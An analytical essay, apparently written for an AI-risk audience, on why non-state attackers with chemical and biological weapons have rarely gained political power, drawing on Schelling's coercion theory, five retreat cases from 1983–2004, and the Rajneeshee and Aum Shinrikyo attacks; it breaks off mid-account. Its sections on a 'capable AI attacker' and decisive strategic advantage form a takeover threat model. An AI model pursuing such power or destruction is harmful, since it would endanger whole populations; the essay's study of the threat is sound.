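# Why terrorists with mass-casualty weapons have rarely achieved political goals, and what this implies for a capable AI attacker

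## What it means to turn destructive capacity into power

A few non-state groups and individuals have made or used chemical and biological weapons, and none of them gained political power by doing so. The best known, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars. It released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and its leaders ended up in prison. Other movements have taken control of provinces and even whole states with little more than rifles and home-made bombs.

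Terrorists with mass-casualty weapons have rarely achieved political goals, partly because of the failings of particular groups. A more general reason is that killing people is a different task from getting something out of the survivors, and an attacker can be good at the first and very bad at the second.

### Terrorism, mass-casualty weapons and political goals

Terrorism is violence by a non-state actor against civilians, meant to influence a wider audience for a political end. Scholars dispute nearly every part of that definition. In *Defining Terrorism*, Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić (2026) coded 470 definitions from academics, governments and international bodies. Violence or force appeared in 78 percent of them and a political element in 70 percent, but civilian victims appeared in only 25.5 percent and a non-state perpetrator in 3.2 percent. Their own definition requires neither of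 the last two, because terrorists also attack soldiers and police and, in their view, states can commit terrorism too. The narrower definition is still useful because it separates the bombing of a market from the ambush of an army patrol, and some of the disagreement over whether terrorism works stems from which of these researchers counted.

The research consortium START, which runs the Global Terrorism Database, has used a definition of terrorism for its 1970–1997 records that requires a non-state actor but not civilian victims, and that allows economic, religious and social goals as well as political ones. The database's criteria also include evidence of an intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people other than the immediate victims. Someone who only wants a population dead, and does not care who hears about it, has no audience to influence, so the word "terrorist" fits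 such a person poorly.

A mass-casualty weapon is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could kill very many people in one attack. The official phrase, "weapon of mass destruction", has roughly the same meaning but has come to be used more broadly. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined it as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any later inventions with comparable destructive effect (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *New weapons of mass destruction*, 1979). By 2012, more than 40 definitions had some official or semi-official standing (Carus, *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, 2012). In December 2025 the US president added illicit fentanyl (DEA, *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, 2025), which falls outside the definition used here because it kills people through a drug market rather than in an attack. This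 definition includes weapons that could have killed very many people but didn't, because non-state attacks with chemical and biological agents have mostly killed few people, and a test based on actual deaths would exclude most of the evidence.

A political goal is a change in what a government does, in who governs, or in who lives in a place. Some goals are limited objectives, which are demands over territory, such as the withdrawal of foreign troops or self-rule for a region. Others are maximalist objectives, which are demands to transform or destroy the target's political system or society. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) excludes campaigns that seek only money or the release of prisoners. He also excludes publicity, although he grants that terrorism often wins it. For example, Palestinian attackers killed eleven Israeli Olympians at Munich in 1972, and the United Nations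 General Assembly later invited Yasser Arafat to speak. Excluding publicity is fair, since the invitation did not create a Palestinian state, but it makes terrorism look less useful than the people who practise it may think it is.

### Taking a thing and being given it

*Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of coercion to *Arms and Influence*, a 1966 book by the economist Thomas Schelling. The book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes two uses of violence. Brute force takes or destroys something directly, without needing the target to comply. Coercion gets a target to do something by threatening or inflicting harm that the target can avoid or stop by complying. The same act can be either, depending on its purpose. American cavalry used brute force when they hunted down Comanches to exterminate them, and coercion when they raided villages to make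 the inhabitants behave.

The weaker side loses a contest of brute force, but it may still be able to hurt the stronger side badly, because one side's power to hurt does not cancel out the other's. This is most of terrorism's appeal. Schelling's example is the Jewish militants in Palestine in the late 1940s, who could not expel the British but could cause enough fear and frustration to influence somebody's decision.

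For most of history, as Schelling points out, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could hurt the enemy's people on a large scale. With nuclear weapons, a state can devastate an enemy's cities while the enemy's army is still intact. A small group with a mass-casualty weapon could also bypass the army, which is a large part of why governments fear such groups.

But the shortcut gives an attacker only the power to hurt, and hurting people does not by itself achieve the attacker's goals. Schelling observes that force alone cannot even lead a horse to water; it has to drag the horse there. Force can seize, expel, disable, confine and kill. Anything else requires the victim to do something, even if only to stop or leave.

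### What coercion requires

Most terrorist demands are attempts at compellence, the harder form of coercion. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* distinguishes deterrence, which keeps someone from starting an action, from compellence, which makes someone act. Someone who deters can set a tripwire and wait indefinitely, but someone who compels must move first, set a deadline and have a destination. Compellence works only if four conditions are met.

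A target can comply with a demand only if it understands it. "Do nothing" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far, and "cooperate" doesn't specify when the target has done enough. A tripwire marks the line an opponent must not cross, but a bomb in a railway station doesn't show a government what the bomber wants.

The target also has to believe the threat. Schelling borrows a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who walks past the London police unharmed because he carries explosive in his jacket and they think he would set it off. The chemist attributes his safety to "the belief those people have in my will to use the means". Very destructive weapons make this belief harder to create. If I hold a large bomb and say I will throw it unless you move, you may not believe me until I throw it, and by then the damage is done. Compellence therefore tends to work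 through harm that has already begun and continues until the target yields, as in a long campaign of small bombings rather than a single catastrophe.

A threat works only if the target also believes that the attacker will stop once it complies. Schelling wrote, "The object of a threat is to give somebody a choice", and a victim who expects the same punishment either way has none. The attacker must therefore be able to halt or reverse the harm after the target complies. Contagious disease is a poor instrument for this reason, since whoever releases it may be unable to stop its spread.

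Later scholars have put more weight on the promise of restraint than Schelling did. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a threat more credible but a promise of restraint less credible. They asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a dispute with China, varying how strong China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Greater Chinese power made the threats more credible and the promises less so, and a record of restraint restored the credibility of the promises. Pauly (2025), in *When Do Threats Work?*, finds the same tension in the history of efforts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein concluded that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", so he defied the inspectors.

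The logic fits on one line. Let H be the harm threatened, p the chance of suffering it after refusing, q the chance of suffering it after complying, and C the cost of complying. A target that weighs only these things gives in when

C < (p − q) × H

Suppose complying means a loss of 10, the threatened harm is a loss of 100, and refusal leads to that harm with 80 percent probability. If compliance cuts the probability to 10 percent, it saves the target an expected 70, so the target should give in. If compliance cuts it only to 75 percent, it saves an expected 5, so the target should refuse. The attacker would then have to more than double the harm to make compliance worthwhile, and doing so may make the attacker look even less likely to stop. A deadlier weapon increases the harm but does not by itself make compliance more likely to prevent it.

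The survey and the nuclear cases both concern states, so how far their findings apply to terrorists is a matter of judgement. Terrorist groups are, if anything, worse placed to make credible promises, because they seldom have a record of keeping bargains and a government that settles with one faction may still be bombed by another. Cebul and colleagues discuss Abrahms's argument that the problem is partly psychological. He thinks people infer extreme aims from extreme methods, so the acts that make terrorists' threats believable also lead people to disbelieve their promises to stop. Cebul and colleagues object that this leaves no room for an attacker whose threats and promises are both credible, and they prefer an explanation based on the target's rational calculation.

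Finally, the target has to be able to comply in the time allowed. Schelling's example of a threat that fails this test is one to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. A demand that an entire society change its religion or economic system also fails, because no government could bring that about even within a year. A target may also reject a demand it could meet because it would have to give up too much. A government that would evacuate a distant garrison to avoid further bombings will still refuse to abolish itself, because C is then close to everything it has.

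Coercion usually fails, and it often fails even for states with far more firepower than any terrorist has had. Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method of counting, and that stronger coercers in general have succeeded at compellence in 36 percent of cases. These figures are a reason not to treat failure as peculiar to terrorists. Abrahms found a lower rate for terrorist groups, which achieved 7 percent of their policy objectives, but he counted objectives rather than threats or cases of compellence.

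### Damage and results

Abrahms borrows a distinction from Robert Pape's work on air power between combat effectiveness, which is how much damage an attacker inflicts, and strategic effectiveness, which is how far the attacker achieves its political objectives. Schelling finds a gap between the two in Europe during both world wars, when blockade and strategic bombing did terrible harm but neither was enough on its own to make a government give in.

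The atomic bombs on Japan are his main exception. He writes that the United States aimed them less at the dead of Hiroshima than at the survivors in Tokyo. But the United States had already stripped Japan of its defences, could accept a surrender and occupy the islands, and could stop the bombing whenever it chose. No terrorist group has been in a comparable position.

An attacker might want a concession, territory, a government or the removal of a population, and the means differ for each.

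Winning a concession takes the least organization, because the attacker needs no army or administrators, only a way to hurt the target and meet the four requirements above. Holding territory takes people who will stay on it. An attacker may use a weapon to drive out the inhabitants or persuade a foreign garrison to leave, but the land then goes to whoever can occupy it, and that may be the attacker's rival.

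Governing is even more demanding, because taxes, courts and police depend on thousands of people turning up and doing their jobs. Fear can secure some of that cooperation. Schelling notes that Caesar's control of Gaul usually rested on his power to inflict pain, and that he liked to keep several hundred hostages from the tribes he trusted least. Caesar could also punish one tribe and spare its neighbour. A weapon that kills indiscriminately is badly suited to ruling, because people who obey are as likely to die as people who don't, which removes their reason to obey.

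Removing or killing a population is the exception, because it does not require the victims to cooperate. An attacker with this aim is not trying to extract a concession, and so does not need a clear demand or a believable promise. Schelling thought that by August 1945 the United States could probably have exterminated the people of Japan without nuclear weapons, given time and gruesome persistence, because Japan could no longer defend itself. Nuclear weapons made it possible to do this faster. Combat effectiveness and strategic effectiveness are nearly the same only for this aim, because the damage is the objective.

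### Why the record bears on AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in capability large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, lists ways a very advanced AI, or someone controlling one, might gain this advantage, and includes chemical and biological weapons among those that might be enough on their own. He also separates capabilities that their owner can reveal and still use, such as a nuclear arsenal, from those that work only while they stay secret. Under Schelling's distinction, a secret weapon cannot coerce anyone, so its owner has to use it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An attacker could wreck a civilisation without gaining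 control of anything, or might not survive the attack.

The history of terrorism is used as evidence about AI because terrorists are the closest human example of actors with great destructive ambition but little other power. States that own mass-casualty weapons also have armies, treasuries and police, so their successes are weak evidence of what the weapons would achieve alone. The record of a group like Aum Shinrikyo comes closer to showing that. A capable AI attacker here means an AI system acting for its own ends, with at least the skill of the best human experts in the relevant sciences and in planning. Such a system might not share the terrorists' technical failings, so their low death tolls are limited evidence of the harm it could do. It would still have to meet the requirements of coercion to make people obey it, though most of those requirements would not apply if its goal were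 to eliminate people.

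## Attacks after which governments changed course, 1983 to 2004

Coercion by small groups sometimes appears to work. Between 1983 and 2004, a much stronger government retreated after each of five attacks or campaigns of attacks. These cases provide most of the best evidence that terrorism works, and Robert Pape's claim that about half of suicide campaigns win something rests partly on the ones in Lebanon. But a government that retreated after an attack might have done so anyway, so the strength of each case as evidence depends largely on what the government intended before the violence.

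### Beirut, 1983

US Marines returned to Beirut in September 1982 as part of a multinational peacekeeping force. They were there to help get Israeli and Syrian troops out of Lebanon and to strengthen the Lebanese government and army during a civil war. On 23 October 1983 a suicide bomber from a pro-Iranian Shia faction drove a truck into their barracks at Beirut airport and killed 241 Americans. An almost simultaneous attack on the French headquarters brought the day's deaths to 299. The attackers wanted the force out of Lebanon, and the Marines had left by the end of February 1984.

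Abrahms scores this as a total success for Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Shia movement that later came to run much of southern Lebanon. But to make his claim that terrorism fails harder to support, he credits terrorism with every success in his sample, whatever else may have contributed. His score therefore doesn't show why the peacekeepers left.

*When Do Leaders Change Course?* (Evans and Potter, 2019) uses declassified records to reconstruct the Reagan administration's arguments, and concludes that the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut did not cause the withdrawal from Lebanon. The cabinet was already split. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, wanted the Marines out, while George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, wanted to widen their mission. Each side took the bombing as proof that it had been right.

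Reagan sided with Shultz. Within days he signed orders allowing American forces to support Lebanese army units outside Beirut. His staff had drafted the orders before the attack and barely changed them afterward. He also defended the mission on television, and the White House's pollster then found that two-thirds of voters agreed that Americans should not be driven out of Lebanon.

Support for the mission inside the administration began to weaken in December, after Syrian forces shot down two American aircraft during a botched air raid on Syrian positions. McFarlane lost faith in the mission, and officials started planning a gradual reduction. On 1 February 1984 Reagan approved in principle a smaller replacement force, though the next day he still told reporters that his critics might be willing to surrender but he wasn't. Then anti-government militias attacked in and around Beirut, a whole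 brigade of the Lebanese army deserted, and within a week the army had collapsed. On 7 February Reagan agreed to bring the Marines home.

If Evans and Potter are right, the Americans changed course because of something closer to brute force than to coercion. The militias took West Beirut and broke the army that the Marines had come to build up, which left the mission without a purpose. The timing fits their account. On 8 February the British government, which had its own contingent in Beirut, told Parliament that conditions had worsened sharply over the previous few days and that the Lebanese government had resigned (Hansard 1984).

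There is still a good case that the bombing helped cause the withdrawal. It killed 241 of the 264 Americans whose deaths in Lebanon Reagan later reported to Congress. Vice President George H.W. Bush visited the Marines soon afterwards and came home convinced that the government urgently needed a plan to leave. He chaired the decisive meeting on 7 February, while Shultz was away in Grenada. By then a White House poll had found a majority for immediate withdrawal, and Reagan was running for re-election. *Multinational Force II, Phase Four (27 December 1983 to 21 March 1984)* argues that by the end American policy had no aim except a face-saving exit.

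The administration's explanation included both causes. In a document now at the Reagan Library (2025), it described the Marines as having "become a target in an area that is no longer under government control". In his announcement of 7 February (Reagan Library, 1984), Reagan said that even before the latest fighting he had been considering how to reposition American forces to take the initiative away from the terrorists.

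Declassified minutes are good evidence of what officials told each other, but weaker evidence of electoral motives, which politicians have reason not to write down. Still, if Reagan wanted an excuse to leave, the October bombing gave him an obvious one, and he declined to use it for the next three months. The bombing probably made the mission easier to abandon once it had failed on other grounds. Evans and Potter suggest that it may even have delayed the departure. In 1982 Weinberger had managed to get the Marines out early, and without the bombing he might have done it again while Reagan's attention was elsewhere. This is speculation, though no more so than assuming that the Marines would have stayed.

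Would-be imitators drew lessons from the attack before the archives opened. According to American Heritage, Osama bin Laden later cited the hasty U.S. withdrawal as evidence of how Americans respond to attack. An attack can encourage others even if it contributed little to the result.

### Budyonnovsk, 1995

By June 1995 Russia was winning its war against the separatists in Chechnya. Its army held the capital, Grozny, and was pushing the remaining fighters out of their strongholds in the southern mountains. On 14 June the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev led more than a hundred fighters into the southern Russian town of Budyonnovsk and took well over a thousand people hostage in its hospital. He demanded an end to the war, the withdrawal of Russian troops and negotiations with the Chechen leadership.

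Russian forces stormed the hospital but failed to take it. While President Boris Yeltsin was at a summit in Canada, Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin negotiated with Basayev by telephone, partly on live television. Chernomyrdin agreed to a ceasefire and peace talks and gave the raiders safe passage home. About 130 people had died, many of them during the assault.

The case that the raid caused the change in policy is stronger here than in Beirut. Russia had held unsuccessful talks with the separatists before, but it had no plan to stop an offensive that was succeeding. Within days of the raid, the government publicly reversed course in direct exchange for the hostages. The ceasefire also gave the Chechen fighters time to regroup when they badly needed it.

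Unlike bombing, hostage-taking also lets the target see that the harm will stop if it complies, because the attacker can release the captives and has little reason to keep them after getting away. In the previous section's inequality, this means q is low. But the attacker loses its leverage once it releases them. Negotiators signed a military agreement at the end of July, but it left Chechnya's political status open, and it broke down in October after a bomb gravely wounded the Russian commander.

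Russian troops left Chechnya after a peace agreement in August 1996, though Russia invaded again in 1999. By the time of the agreement, Chechen fighters had retaken Grozny, the war was deeply unpopular in Russia, and Yeltsin had faced an election that summer. The raid arguably won only a pause, and Russia withdrew because it had lost Grozny and its public was exhausted by the war. But without the pause, there might have been no Chechen force left to retake the city.

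### Southern Lebanon, 2000

Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982 and by 1985 had pulled back to a strip along the border, which it held with an allied Lebanese militia. Hezbollah, which wanted Israel out of Lebanon altogether, attacked Israeli soldiers and the militia for fifteen years with roadside bombs, rockets and ambushes, typically killing about two dozen Israeli soldiers a year. It also fired rockets into northern Israel, but soldiers were its main target.

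Ehud Barak promised during Israel's 1999 election campaign to bring the troops home from Lebanon within a year, and won. He hoped to withdraw as part of a peace agreement with Syria, which had great influence there. When the talks failed in the spring of 2000, he decided to withdraw without an agreement. The allied militia collapsed as the withdrawal began, and the last Israeli soldiers crossed the border on 24 May, several weeks ahead of schedule.

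Barak had therefore already planned to withdraw, but the plan was itself a response to Hezbollah's campaign, so it is only weak evidence against the campaign's influence. Israeli parents had organised against the occupation after two helicopters carrying troops to Lebanon collided in 1997, killing 73. The collision was an accident, but the troops were on their way to a war that Hezbollah kept going. It is hard to see why an Israeli politician would have made withdrawal an election promise without the steady losses.

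The opposing argument is that Israel left because it had little at stake. It had no claim to the strip and held it only to protect its northern towns, so when enough Israelis came to think that the occupation led to more deaths than it prevented, Israel had little reason to stay. Hezbollah's record shows how much the stakes mattered. Abrahms credits the movement with total success in expelling Israel from Lebanon and no success in its goal of destroying Israel, though the group, its weapons and its enemy were the same in both cases.

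This case comes closest of the five to coercion as Schelling described it, because the demand was clear and the harm continued until the target complied. But it was largely a guerrilla campaign against an army on foreign soil, so it is weak evidence about attacks on civilians.

### The Saudi bases, 2003

The United States kept forces in Saudi Arabia after the 1991 Gulf War, mainly to patrol the skies over southern Iraq. Bin Laden made their presence near Islam's holiest places a central grievance in his 1996 declaration of war. On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. In April 2003 the American and Saudi defence ministers announced that almost all of the roughly 5,000 troops normally based in the kingdom would leave, and only a few hundred trainers stayed.

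The best evidence that the attacks influenced the withdrawal of American troops from Saudi Arabia comes from Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary. He told *Vanity Fair* in spring 2003 that the troops had been a huge recruiting device for al-Qaeda, and he counted their removal among the benefits of the Iraq war, so at least one senior official had the grievance over their presence in mind.

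But the troops' main task had been to contain Saddam Hussein, and the invasion of Iraq had just removed him. The Saudi government had restricted what American aircraft could do from its territory, and the Air Force now moved to a command centre it had already built in Qatar. The patrols would have ended with Saddam's rule whether or not bin Laden had objected to them. Without September 11, the United States may well not have invaded Iraq, but in that case the attacks that led American troops to leave Saudi Arabia also brought more than 100,000 of them into another Arab country.

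Abrahms rates al-Qaeda's aim of expelling the United States from the Persian Gulf as a limited success, a category he counts as neither success nor failure. He finds no success on its other three aims, which were to break America's ties with Israel, to break America's ties with Muslim rulers whom al-Qaeda considered apostates, and to spare Muslims from what it called Crusader wars. Even "limited success" seems generous, because American forces only moved from Saudi Arabia to a neighbouring Gulf state, and some returned in 2019.

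### Madrid, 2004

On 11 March 2004, ten bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid, killing 191 people and wounding about 1,500. A loose network of jihadists had planted them, chiefly to make Spain withdraw from the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan. In a general election three days later, the conservative Popular Party, which had sent the troops, lost to the Socialists with 37.6 percent of the vote to their 42.6 percent. Spanish troops had left Iraq by the end of May.

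RANE's *How Do Terrorists Measure Success?* (2017) calls the 2004 Madrid train bombings a rare, clean-cut victory for terrorism. *Does Terrorism Ever Work?* (Rose and Murphy, 2007) calls them a partial victory, since Spain stayed in Afghanistan. It offers them as a counterexample to Abrahms's claim that groups which mainly attack civilians never get what they want.

The Socialists had opposed the Iraq war long before the bombings. Their leader, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, had promised to bring the troops home unless the United Nations took charge in Iraq by 30 June, as Statewatch's *Zapatero orders the return of Spanish troops from Iraq* recounts. The promise was popular, because about 90 percent of Spaniards had opposed the government's support for the war, according to DW's *Spain To Withdraw Troops From Iraq* (2004). So if the bombers succeeded, they did so by helping to elect a party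 that already meant to do most of what they wanted, not by persuading a government to change its mind.

Zapatero departed from the promise in one respect, by giving the order on 18 April, ten weeks before the deadline. He said that he did not expect a suitable UN resolution (quoted in DW's *Spanish Pull-Out Puts Pressure on U.S. Allies in Iraq*, 2004). Fear of another attack may have influenced him, but most voters supported the pledge, which gave him reason enough to act on it early.

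Polls from before the attack give conflicting evidence on whether the Socialists would have won anyway. Rose and Murphy give the Popular Party a five-point lead. In his reply, Abrahms cites surveys showing a technical tie and notes that many voters were undecided and that undecided Spaniards tended to vote for the left. But in six pre-attack polls that the sociologist Narciso Michavila collected in the Elcano Royal Institute's *War, Terrorism and Elections*, 59 to 70 percent of respondents expected the Popular Party to win, and no more than 13 percent expected the Socialists to.

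Michavila estimates that the attacks brought out 1.7 million people who had not planned to vote, kept 300,000 others at home and changed the choice of 1.1 million. The Socialists won by about 1.26 million votes, so effects of that size could easily have decided the election. He thinks the result required the combination of an existing desire for a change of government, the Iraq war and the bombs.

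Estimates like these lean on surveys, and people may misreport how they would have voted in a world without the attack. Montalvo (2011), in *Voting after the Bombings*, found a way round this. Spaniards living abroad had cast their votes before the bombs went off, and officials count those ballots separately. (Postal votes from inside Spain go into the ordinary ballot boxes, where nobody can tell them apart.) Voters abroad could therefore serve as a control group. The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares how each group's vote changed from one election to the next:

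effect = (home vote in 2004 − home vote in 2000) − (absentee vote in 2004 − absentee vote in 2000)

The Popular Party's share fell from 44.5 percent in 2000 to 37.6 percent in 2004, a drop of about 7 points. If its share among absentee voters had fallen by 2 points (an invented figure), the estimate would be that the bombings reduced its share by about 5 points. Montalvo found that the attack had an important effect on the election, taking votes from the conservatives and adding to the Socialists' share.

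The comparison allows for emigrants voting differently from people at home, provided the difference would have stayed the same without the attack. It might not have, since people abroad did not live through the same campaign. A larger limitation is that the method measures the combined effect of everything that happened between the absentee vote and polling day, not just the effect of the bombs.

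The government spent those three days blaming ETA, the Basque separatist group, even as the evidence increasingly pointed to Islamists. It had an incentive to do so, because an attack by ETA would have helped a party with a strong record against Basque terrorism, whereas an attack by jihadists would remind voters of Iraq. Abrahms argues that this apparent deception lost the government more votes than its policy in Iraq did. Montalvo's result cannot show whether this is right, because an honest government might have lost fewer votes or more.

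Abrahms also points out that terrorism usually pushes voters to the right, towards politicians who oppose concessions. He concedes that Spain does not fit his theory that people infer extreme aims from extreme methods. Many Spaniards concluded that the attackers wanted Spain out of Iraq, and in one poll 49 percent thought withdrawal would make Islamist attacks less likely. Abrahms accepts that attacks on civilians might work where the public is already convinced that the attackers' aims are limited, though he denies that Madrid proves this.

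### What the five cases have in common

In each case the attackers had a limited objective, either to make soldiers leave a place or to stop a war there. The same groups got nothing when they demanded more, such as Israel's destruction in Hezbollah's case or an end to America's alliances in al-Qaeda's.

Most of these governments could give way without losing much. Spain had about 1,300 soldiers in Iraq, roughly 1 percent of the foreign troops there, and RANE judges that their departure did not significantly alter the war effort. The United States had 1,800 Marines in Beirut, and Israel did not want to keep southern Lebanon for its own sake. Russia was the exception because it regarded Chechnya as part of its own territory, and it alone went back to war to recover what it had conceded.

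These cases fit the conditions that the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter set out for wearing a state down. As the review *The effectiveness of terrorism* summarises them, the state must have little interest in the issue, face limits on how hard it can retaliate, and be sensitive to losses from violence. Prominent politicians in Washington, Jerusalem and Madrid also already wanted to withdraw or had promised to, so the attackers could strengthen one side of an existing argument, which is easier than starting one.

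The victims in Beirut and southern Lebanon were mainly soldiers, so Israel's withdrawal, the fullest success of the five, was mostly not achieved through terrorism as defined here. All five cases were chosen because a government retreated, so they cannot show that attacks sharing their features usually succeed. ETA, for example, also had a territorial aim but never got a Basque state.

None of these attackers used a mass-casualty weapon. They used truck bombs, rifles, roadside explosives and hijacked airliners, and killing more people did not gain them more. Israel withdrew from all of southern Lebanon except a small disputed area after Hezbollah had killed its soldiers a few at a time. After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning, the United States invaded two countries and moved an air base. Five cases cannot establish a trend, but research by Eric Gould and Esteban Klor, which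 *The effectiveness of terrorism* also reviews, found a similar pattern in Israeli opinion. Local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory until the violence passed a certain level, after which their support for concessions fell.

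## Two sects that sought power with biological and chemical agents, 1984 to 1995

The attackers in Beirut, Budyonnovsk and Madrid used ordinary weapons to try to make soldiers leave a place or stop fighting there. In the same period, two religious sects set out to govern, one in an Oregon county and the other in Japan. Both used biological or chemical agents, and neither came close to taking power.

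### A county election in Oregon

Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh settled in Oregon in 1981, after his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, bought a 64,000-acre ranch near the village of Antelope. In 1982 Sheela had about 60 of them move into Antelope, where they outvoted the residents and won control of the village council, according to the Oregon History Project. The sect also tried to turn the ranch into a city. When opponents blocked that in late 1983, the leaders turned their attention to the Wasco County Court, the county's governing body. Two of its three seats were up for election in November 1984.

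The county had too many voters for the sect to outnumber. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* describes how the sect's leaders brought in homeless people from cities across the United States to register as voters, and planned to make their opponents too sick to vote. That autumn, members of the sect contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in The Dalles, the county seat, with salmonella. The bacteria made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital, but killed nobody. According to Food Safety News, the attack was a trial run for poisoning the town's water supply closer to election day.

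The sect never carried out the second poisoning. It boycotted the election once it was clear that officials would not let the homeless recruits vote. Slate's *The largest bioterror attack in U.S. history began at Taco Time* (2014) gives more credit to the townspeople, who suspected an attack and turned out in force to vote against the sect's candidates. Both explanations can be true, and neither has much to do with the quality of the weapon.

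The scheme was closer to brute force than to coercion. It demanded nothing of the victims and worked best if they never learned they had been attacked. But even with voters sick, the sect still had to win its seats in a lawful election run by other people, who could decide who was eligible to vote. An outbreak large enough to let a small minority win would also have given them a good reason to postpone the vote.

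Health investigators at first blamed restaurant workers for the outbreak. The truth emerged a year later, when Rajneesh publicly accused Sheela of the poisoning after she had fallen out with him and left for Europe. Probably no more than a dozen leaders had known about it, according to OUPblog. Prosecutors eventually charged seven members over murder plots, including one to shoot the top federal prosecutor in Oregon. Sheela and the commune's nurse, Ma Anand Puja, pleaded guilty in 1986 and served 29 months in prison. Rajneesh had already left the country in November 1985, after accepting a conviction for immigration offences without admitting guilt, and the commune closed.

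### Aum Shinrikyo's beliefs, money and recruits

The Japanese sect was larger, richer and far more violent. Chizuo Matsumoto, a half-blind acupuncturist previously fined for breaking the medicines law, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. In 1987 he took the name Shoko Asahara and renamed his group Aum Shinrikyo, roughly "Aum Supreme Truth".

Much of what outsiders know about Aum's weapons comes from its imprisoned leaders. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, began interviewing them about three years before his team published its findings as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). A revised edition also appeared in Japanese, as *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Each visit lasted an hour at most, and the interviewers could not make recordings. The head of the biological programme would not talk to them, so their account of the programme relies heavily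 on Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, who saw the work only intermittently.

Asahara's prophecies grew darker over several years. At first he taught that a catastrophe was coming and that he could avert it if 30,000 people became renunciates, followers who cut all ties with their families and gave the sect everything they owned. By the end of 1989 Aum had about 4,000 members, but only 390 were renunciates. Meanwhile, he had begun to teach that only Aum's followers would be saved, and then that the sect should bring the catastrophe forward.

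In a sermon in April 1989 he added a doctrine called *poa*, which held that an enlightened person may kill someone who is building up bad karma, because death spares the victim a worse rebirth. The doctrine offered a religious justification for a murder his disciples had committed two months earlier. They had strangled a member who wanted to leave and who knew that the sect had secretly burned the body of a man who drowned during a religious exercise.

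Aum raised money from the renunciates' property and from ceremonies. It falsely claimed that a university laboratory had found unusual DNA in Asahara's blood, and followers paid the equivalent of thousands of dollars to drink a vial of it. By 1995, according to Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's project.

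Some of the recruits were highly educated. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and left a research job at Kobe Steel. Fumihiro Joyu quit Japan's space agency after a month. Seiichi Endo had done graduate research on viruses at Kyoto University, and Nakagawa was a newly qualified physician. Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. His parents shut him in the family home to keep him away from Aum, but he escaped and moved into one of its centres. Most recruits were looking for spiritual experience or an explanation of experiences they had already had. Aum had not recruited them for a war, and they had no training in politics or soldiering.

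### The election of February 1990

In July 1989 Asahara announced that Aum would run for parliament. He told his followers that Armageddon was too close for grass-roots work and that they needed political power to prevent it. Danzig and colleagues report that he had also decided that if he could not win control of the country through an election, he would take that as a sign from the gods to go ahead with his plans for destruction.

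The sect's Truth Party put up 25 candidates in Tokyo for the House of Representatives, including Asahara and most of his senior disciples. They campaigned with balloons and soft toys. A weekly magazine had begun a seven-part exposé of the sect in October 1989, and families whose relatives had left them to join Aum had hired a lawyer, Tsutsumi Sakamoto. He told Aum's representatives that he would make his findings public. Early on 4 November, six disciples broke into his home and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son. The family's disappearance made press coverage of the sect worse.

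Asahara still predicted victory, but he won 1,783 of about 500,000 votes, and none of the sect's candidates won a seat. The campaign cost about $7 million, and one of Sakamoto's killers fled with another $1.5 million. Many renunciates who had left the compounds to canvass rediscovered ordinary life and did not return.

Bleek considers this defeat the trigger for Aum's shift from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it, but the order of events suggests it played a smaller role. Before the campaign, Asahara had already decided to hasten Armageddon and told Joyu to prepare to turn the sect into an army. In 1989, while planning Sakamoto's murder, Asahara had asked which poison was the strongest, and Murai had answered botulinum. The defeat probably removed the alternative to violence, and perhaps some members who might have objected.

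### A cabinet waiting for a war

After the election Asahara told his followers that Freemasons and Jews were conspiring to conquer the world and crush Aum, and that great disasters would soon strike everyone outside the sect. He expected Aum to survive the coming war and rule what was left. By 1994 the sect had its own ministries. Murai ran science and technology, Endo health, and Joyu foreign affairs. Asahara's mistress was finance minister, and his third daughter, aged about eleven, headed his secretariat. The Tokyo District Court sentenced Asahara to death in 2004, finding that he had dreamed of ruling Japan as its king in the name of saving it.

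Aum bought rifles, machinery for making more of them and a surplus military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. It also bought land in Australia to look for uranium, and members went to Serbia to search the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla for an earthquake machine. Bleek describes these efforts as a mixture of science and science fiction, pursued with a short attention span.

Asahara's sermons varied over the years on whether he expected the war or intended to start it. After the arrests, prosecutors and former members described plans for a large sarin attack on Tokyo followed by an armed uprising. Nobody in the sect seems to have worked out why Japan's soldiers, police and civil servants would then obey Aum's ministers.

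### Botulinum and anthrax

Soon after the election, Asahara ordered his disciples to obtain botulinum. One member fell into a tank of what they produced and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In the spring of 1990 they released the product near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival sect. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing.

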